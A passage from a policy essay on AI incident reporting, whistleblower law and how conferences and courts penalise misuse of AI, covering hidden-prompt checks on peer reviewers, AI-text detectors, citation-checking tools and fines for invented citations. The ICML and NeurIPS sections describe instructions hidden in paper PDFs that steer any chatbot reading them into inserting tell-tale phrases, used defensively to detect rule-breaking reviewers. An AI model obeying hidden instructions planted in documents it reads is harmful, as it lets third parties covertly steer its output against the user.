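In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That is plausible, because colleagues who cannot tell exactly what the three did wrong may avoid anything similar. But the claim comes from people in a dispute with the company, and employees who become more cautious rarely say so. OpenAI's records would be better evidence. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers and to share those reports with directors every quarter. A sharp fall in reports after October, without a similar fall in safety problems found by other means, would support the researchers' fear.

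Outsiders also cannot say whether this was selective enforcement, which depends on how many other OpenAI employees shared similar information in similar ways and kept their jobs. Dismissing three people for exchanges like Korbak's would be hard to defend if such exchanges were routine. If the three went well beyond what colleagues did, the company would have a better case, although a warning might still have been enough.

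The California Legislature wrote SB 53 partly for disputes like this one, but its protections are narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who told only METR would probably have to rely on other laws. One who had also told a manager might be protected by SB 53.

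An employee who qualifies has a strong position. The employee must show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge considering temporary relief must also weigh the chilling effect on other staff. SB 53 does not protect employees who simply broke a confidentiality rule, so the facts that OpenAI and the researchers dispute would probably decide the case.

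New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who raised safety concerns. Cooley points out that the final version dropped that section, leaving workers to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act breaches. It protects contractors as well as employees and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

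### Why public databases mostly hold exposed cases

Volunteers and researchers have built public databases of AI incidents, mainly from news stories and court records. A typical entry, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1453* (2026), concerns Heather Hersh, the lawyer whom the Fifth Circuit fined over false quotations in a brief. It draws on four reports, one from Reuters and three from legal publications. An editor created the entry in April 2026, two months after the fine and about seven months after Hersh filed the brief.

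The database generally includes an incident only after someone has published a report about it. The exception is a "variant", an event with the same causes, harms and AI system as one already listed. Someone could therefore add an unpublicized error like Hersh's, but not a new kind of failure that nobody has written about. The three intrusions that Anthropic found in July could not have appeared in a database like this until Anthropic announced them.

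People who make mistakes also have little reason to report them. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gets a receipt that can prevent a fine, but a lawyer who reports their own fake citation to a public database gets only publicity. The database can still help people understand how a known failure happens and give researchers examples, but it cannot show how common a failure is. Lawyers, for example, are probably overrepresented because judges publish their mistakes.

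These records can also repeat the way a court assigned blame. The entry names Hersh as the person who used the AI but identifies its makers only as "large language model developers". An automated classification lists the main cause as human. That may be fair in her case, but courts sanction lawyers and not software companies, so a count of causes in such a database would show many careless users and few faulty products.

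The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to search news reports and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models. These searches could help a company learn about harm to users, but most of what they find will already be public. The code also requires companies to give users and other businesses a direct way to report incidents, which is more likely to reveal something new.

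### Proposals for near-miss reporting

Lawmakers and researchers proposed better reporting channels before the 2026 disclosures. In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a voluntary federal database of AI security incidents, including near misses. Congress did not pass it. The same year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test their models in good faith. The Senate bill's database would have collected reports from companies as well.

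A near-miss system modelled on NASA's would cover events like the July intrusions, which caused none of the harms covered by the state laws. The aviation system's anonymity would be hard to copy. NASA receives thousands of reports a month from a large workforce, so removing a pilot's name usually hides who wrote the report. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual test might be enough to identify one of them. Regulators could delay publication or combine several reports, but warnings would then be slower or vaguer.

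A reporting scheme also has to protect people from whoever might punish them. A pilot mainly needs protection from the FAA, and NASA's reporting system can provide it because the FAA agreed to it. An AI researcher who reports a near miss may be more worried about losing a job, and a regulator's promise not to fine the company would not help with that. A scheme for AI would need to bind the employer as well as the state.

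New York may be the easiest place to try near-miss reporting. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident, so the office could probably invite near-miss reports without a new law. It could not easily promise immunity, because the attorney general decides whether to seek fines.

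## Ways to make enforcement less arbitrary

Immunity helps people who come forward, but most people who misuse AI never do. Whether anyone penalizes them depends largely on who reads their work and who decides the case. Conferences and courts have tried several ways to reduce the role of luck, and each has drawbacks.

### Checking everyone

In 2026, ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, checked its peer reviewers for prohibited AI use. Some reviewers were barred from using AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers had stated a preference beforehand, and nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule was assigned the strict one.

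*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers hid an instruction in the PDF of every paper. Human readers would not see it, but it told any chatbot given the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The organizers drew each paper's pair at random from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer would almost never write both by accident. A person then checked every match, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues estimate the chance that they wrongly flagged even one review at 1 in 10,000.

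ICML found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. It deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers altogether because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Of the 506, 398 were also authors whom ICML had designated to review in connection with their own submissions. ICML rejected those submissions, 497 papers in total.

This was much fairer than detection in court, because everyone under the strict rule had accepted it and faced the same check. The penalties were less even. The other 108 reviewers had no paper at stake, so they lost only their reviews or their place as reviewers. Any co-authors of the 497 papers lost their work too, even if they had broken no rule. Barring only the offenders from submitting the following year would have spared their co-authors.

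The check also missed people. Agarwal and colleagues admit that it is easy to get around and may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses". Most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but the check could not catch a reviewer who put a chatbot's opinion into their own words. The method was public for almost the whole review period, so anyone it still caught was probably pasting in AI text and barely reading it. Who got caught at ICML now depended on carelessness instead of luck, which is an improvement as long as nobody assumes that the 506 people caught were the only ones who broke the rule.

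NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its papers later that year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the reaction. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, called it a trap that "presumes bad faith". He sometimes converts papers to Word files, which made the hidden text visible, and he initially rejected one paper because he wrongly thought its authors had planted the text to win a good review. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, thinks people blame reviewers too much because they are "the visible point of failure". Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers at ICML overwhelmingly supported it.

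Auer's objection is weaker when the check covers everyone, because the check then singles out nobody as a suspect. Organizers could also announce the check, since ICML's worked even though people knew about it. But the NeurIPS version may be less reliable, because one of its telltale phrases was "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. Unless NeurIPS looks for several phrases together, a match there is much weaker evidence than one at ICML.

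### How much a detector's settings matter

NeurIPS also checked authors for AI use. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) enforced this with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram splits a paper into windows, usually of 250 to 350 words, and flags each one it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI text. The paper's score is the share of windows flagged.

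The organizers worried that a few AI sentences could cause Pangram to flag a whole window, so they tried windows of about 100 words as well. These are the results for the same 971 papers:

| Window size | Scored 50% or more | Scored 90% or more | Scored 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

Rejecting every paper that Pangram scored at 90% or more would have removed about 415 papers with the usual windows and about 123 with the smaller ones. NeurIPS chose the smaller windows, knowing they would miss more AI-written papers. Of ten test papers that ChatGPT had written, only seven reached 90% with those windows, while all ten scored 100% with the usual ones. Wrongful accusations are probably rare, since none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, scored even 50% with the usual windows. But NeurIPS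 used just ten short samples to test which kinds of AI editing Pangram would flag.

It then rejected 178 papers with no ordinary right of appeal, for different reasons:

- 77 scored at least 90%.
- 79 scored at least 80%, and an author had either submitted several solo papers or had another paper rejected.
- 22 scored at least 50%, and the authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had to prove that they had followed the rule. They needed a version history that included a draft from before they used AI.

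Treating a false denial more severely is reasonable and gives people a reason to disclose. But this rule sets a lower bar for an author who truthfully denies using AI than for one who admits to some. The rule on authors' other papers is harder to defend, since a co-author could lose a paper because of a colleague's separate submission. Authors who do not keep old drafts could not prove their innocence.

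ICLR, a third machine-learning conference, uses detectors only to decide which papers need a closer look. It penalizes authors only if a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence, such as an invented reference. This protects people from a detector's mistakes and ties the penalty to something harmful. However, the outcome again depends partly on how closely a busy reviewer reads the paper.

### Checking citations by machine

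Courts can detect invented citations without hidden text, because anyone can look a citation up. The equivalent of ICML's check would be software that looks up every citation in every brief. Liu and colleagues have measured how well AI systems can do this. They planted errors in half of a set of short excerpts, most of them from real appeal briefs filed before 2022, and asked the systems to pick out the faulty ones. The scores therefore apply to flagging passages, not whole filings.

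Recall is the share of the planted errors that a system finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0% when it could search legal databases. Rearranging the formula gives its precision:

*P* = F1 × *R* ÷ (2*R* − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

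About six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8, had a smaller share of false alarms. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 68.8%. Newer models probably do better than either.

Precision also depends on how common errors are, and they were very common in this test. Of the 4,499 citations in the full dataset, 1,107 were faulty, or about a quarter. For every 100 faulty citations, GPT-5 raised about 84 correct flags and 122 false ones. If the excerpts used for scoring had the same mix as the full dataset, there were about 306 sound citations for every 100 faulty ones, so GPT-5 raised about 40 false alarms per 100 sound citations. The same calculation gives about 6 for Claude Code. Applying those rates to briefs with fewer errors gives the following:

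| Share of citations that are faulty | GPT-5 flags that are correct | Claude Code flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (as in the test) | 41% | 76% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

If 1% of citations are faulty, a court that issued a fine for every citation Claude Code flagged would fine people for about ten sound citations for each faulty one. The tool is still useful for choosing which citations a clerk should check. The clerk would check about 7% of the citations and find 63% of the faulty ones. With GPT-5, the clerk would check about 40% and find 84%.

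The false alarms would also fall more often on lawyers who cite obscure decisions. The excerpts used for scoring included 132 genuine citations that the systems could not look up directly in CourtListener, a free database. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 66% of these, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A court could largely avoid this by connecting the software to a complete commercial database. Liu and colleagues want free public access to all case law, which would also help people without lawyers check their own work. They point to Canada, where a free site covers nearly all decisions since 2001.

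Courts could run citation-checking software when a brief arrives and send the flags to the filer, who would have a few days to explain or correct them. This would protect opponents who cannot afford to look up cases. But some lawyers would stop checking and rely on the court, and their remaining errors would be the kinds that software finds hardest to catch. For example, GPT-5 found only 52.8% of wrong page references.

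### Publishing the price

Better detection does not make penalties consistent. In December 2025 Oregon's Court of Appeals tried to make them consistent by setting an amount for each type of error. After reading what other courts had ordered, Chief Judge Lagesen set the penalty at $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The lawyer's brief had two invented citations and one false statement of law, so he or she owed $2,000. Lagesen thought these amounts reasonable for what appeared to be a first offence. A higher penalty for false quotations makes sense because they are harder to notice than cases that do not exist.

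Days later, the federal judge in the Oregon winery case applied the formula to 15 invented cases and eight quotations, which produced the $15,500 fine, as NWSidebar explains. But the Court of Appeals soon began to depart from its own formula. In March 2026, a lawyer's brief contained 15 invented citations and at least nine invented quotations, for which the formula gave a fine of at least $16,500. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the opinion, which capped the fine at $10,000 and found that the lawyer had played down the problem until the hearing. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* reports that the court noted the lawyer's serious health problems. This lawyer therefore owed $5,500 less than the lawyer in the winery case for almost the same number of fabrications.

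In *Williams v. Honl* (Oregon Court of Appeals, 2026), decided in April, six of the nine cases in a brief did not contain the quotations or legal points attributed to them. Instead of a fine, which would have been at least $6,000 under the formula, the court awarded the opponent's legal fees of $8,044.25. The court could do this only because the opponent had a lawyer, since people who represent themselves cannot recover fees. In May the Oregon Court of Appeals (2026) charged a plaintiff a flat $500 for several invented cases.

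Judge Linda Kevins of the New York Supreme Court, Suffolk County, a trial court, used a different method in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (2026). An associate had copied much of a brief from another lawyer's filing, including its fake cases. Kevins attached a 12-page chart showing what had counted for and against each lawyer in earlier decisions. She then applied three factors from an Oklahoma ruling: whether the lawyers had verified their sources, whether they had promptly admitted and corrected the errors, and whether the firm had supervised them properly. She fined the associate and the supervisor $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 of the opponent's fees.

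The table compares the Oregon prices with what courts ordered. The first three rows come from Kevins's chart. The Oregon prices are minimums, because some of these briefs also misdescribed real cases.

| Case | False material | Oregon price | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hall* (New York, bereaved lawyer) | 3 cases | $1,500 | Admonishment |
| *Benjamin* (New York) | 5 cases | $2,500 | $1,000 fine |
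| *Wadsworth* (Wyoming) | 8 cases | $4,000 | $5,000 in fines, split among three lawyers |
| *Cassata* (New York) | 2 cases, 3 quotations or statements | $4,000 | $2,000 in fines, $8,000 in fees |
| Oregon appeal, March 2026 | 15 cases, 9 quotations | $16,500 | $10,000 fine |
| *Couvrette* (Oregon winery) | 15 cases, 8 quotations | $15,500 | $15,500 fine, about $94,700 in fees and costs, dismissal |

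Oregon's price list is easier to predict and quicker to apply, but the number of fakes is a poor measure of blame because it depends on the tool and the length of the brief as much as on the lawyer. The list also sets no penalty for lying to the court, which should carry the largest one, and it does not settle who in a firm should pay. Kevins's method addresses both problems, but it takes far more work, and another judge could weigh the same considerations differently.

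Publishing low penalty amounts could even weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, where 1% of unchecked briefs lead to a penalty, a single $500 charge makes the expected cost of not checking $5. Penalties as low as Oregon's need much better detection to work.

A sensible compromise would be to publish a starting fine, multiply it by a fixed factor for deceit or a repeat offence, and require judges to explain any departure. Courts would also have to publicize these rules. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* tells filers what to verify and warns of fines, fees and dismissal, but does not list the amounts.

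### Expecting opponents to speak up

ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that some judges now criticize lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fake citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the other side its fees because that side had not alerted the court to the fakes. A Minnesota judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, but did not sanction him.

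In a California dispute over a pet dog, one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer, representing Joan Pablo Torres Campos, did not notice and put them into a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. The appeals court agreed that relying on the fake cases was an error but held that Torres had lost the right to complain about it.

A duty to check would expose some of the fakes in routine passages that nobody now looks up, but it would also shift work onto people who have done nothing wrong. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, calls sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate a "slippery slope."

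Wilkinson is right about sanctions, but the result in *Noland* is easier to defend. A court that awards lawyers their costs when they find a fake citation, and nothing when they miss it, gives them a reason to check without punishing anyone for an opponent's mistake. Torres's lawyer did worse than miss a fake, because she put it into an order without checking it. But her client bore the loss, even though the trial court had missed the same fakes. Courts should exempt people without lawyers from any duty to check an opponent's citations, since many of them could not do it.

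### Keeping a central record

Judges who set penalties by comparison need to know what other judges have done. Lagesen and Kevins both refer readers to Charlotin's database because the courts have no list of their own. Relying on scattered records risks errors. Kevins's chart, for example, lists the $15,000 recommended for Ramirez in Indiana instead of the final $6,000.

In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company, suggests extending a bankruptcy rule to AI-related sanctions. The rule requires the federal courts' administrative office to publish figures on sanctions against debtors' lawyers, and Roberts says publishing them has not discouraged legitimate arguments. Judges would still be free to decide each case.

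Totals alone would not help a judge choose a penalty, though. The judge would need an entry for each case, updated whenever a higher court changed the result. The record should also include warnings and decisions not to sanction, which are common. A list of sanctions alone would make courts look harsher than they are, and judges who followed it would set higher penalties. An official record would also make being caught more damaging, giving people another reason to hide mistakes. Leaving out lawyers' names would reduce that problem, though anyone could still find the names in the court's files.

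### Should Rule 11's safe harbor go?

Rodriguez proposes changes to how courts apply Rule 11. Official guidance would state that lawyers must confirm that their authorities exist and support the point. Judges could impose sanctions on their own initiative without finding bad faith, which would remove a difference between courts in New York and Indiana. They could also award the opponent's costs without a motion. In a 2005 survey that Rodriguez cites, 55% of federal trial judges said that Rule 11 should compensate as well as deter. Awarding costs this way would compensate for real harm, but it would also make penalties vary more.

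The most contested proposal would end the 21-day safe harbor for invented citations. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer, Hillary, who finds fake cases in a brief by her opponent, Hal. If she seeks sanctions and Hal withdraws the cases within the 21 days, the judge may never learn of them, though Hillary may have a professional duty to report him. She could expose them in her own brief, but she would lose the chance to recover her costs. The rule thus encourages Hillary to keep quiet, even though other judges criticize lawyers who do.

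Rodriguez is right about lawyers like Hal, because the safe harbor mostly protects people who have already been caught. The worry about discouraging bold advocacy is no stronger here than for the bad-faith standard. It is less clear how much the change would achieve, because judges started most of the 50 federal cases in Rodriguez's table on their own initiative, and the safe harbor does not apply to those. The table also omits the cases that the safe harbor did resolve, because nobody filed a motion in them.

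Abolishing the safe harbor would also hurt lawyers who find their own mistakes. At present, if a lawyer withdraws a fake before anyone complains, the opponent has no basis for a sanctions motion. Without the safe harbor, the opponent could seek sanctions over an error the lawyer had voluntarily confessed, whereas Kaplow and Shavell's theory calls for lower penalties for people who report themselves.

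The two aims are compatible if protection depends on who raises the error first. A lawyer who tells the court and the opponent that a cited case does not exist, before anyone else has raised it, should pay only the costs the opponent has wasted on it. Once the opponent has raised it, the lawyer should lose that protection, though a prompt and full admission should still reduce the penalty. Sullivan & Cromwell would get that reduction for its prompt letter. The lawyer in *Williams v. Honl* would not, because she asked to file a new brief only after reading her opponent's and did not explain what had gone wrong.

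Some lawyers might exploit this protection by filing unchecked briefs and correcting them later. Courts could limit it to one use in five years, as the FAA does for pilots, but they would need a confidential record of who had used it. Disputes could also become less civil if opponents went straight to the judge instead of calling a colleague first. Judges could prevent that by giving nearly as much credit for an admission made within a day or two of a private warning.

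A correction would still appear in the public file, so some lawyers would prefer to stay silent, though courts can limit the damage by not writing an opinion about it. The protection would give a clearer choice to someone like Sethi, who passed off two fake cases as typing errors. Admitting the fakes would have done him very little harm, and lying would have given the court even stronger grounds to suspend him.

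Judges can offer this without waiting for an amendment. Rule 11 allows sanctions but does not require them, so a judge could announce the policy in a standing order.
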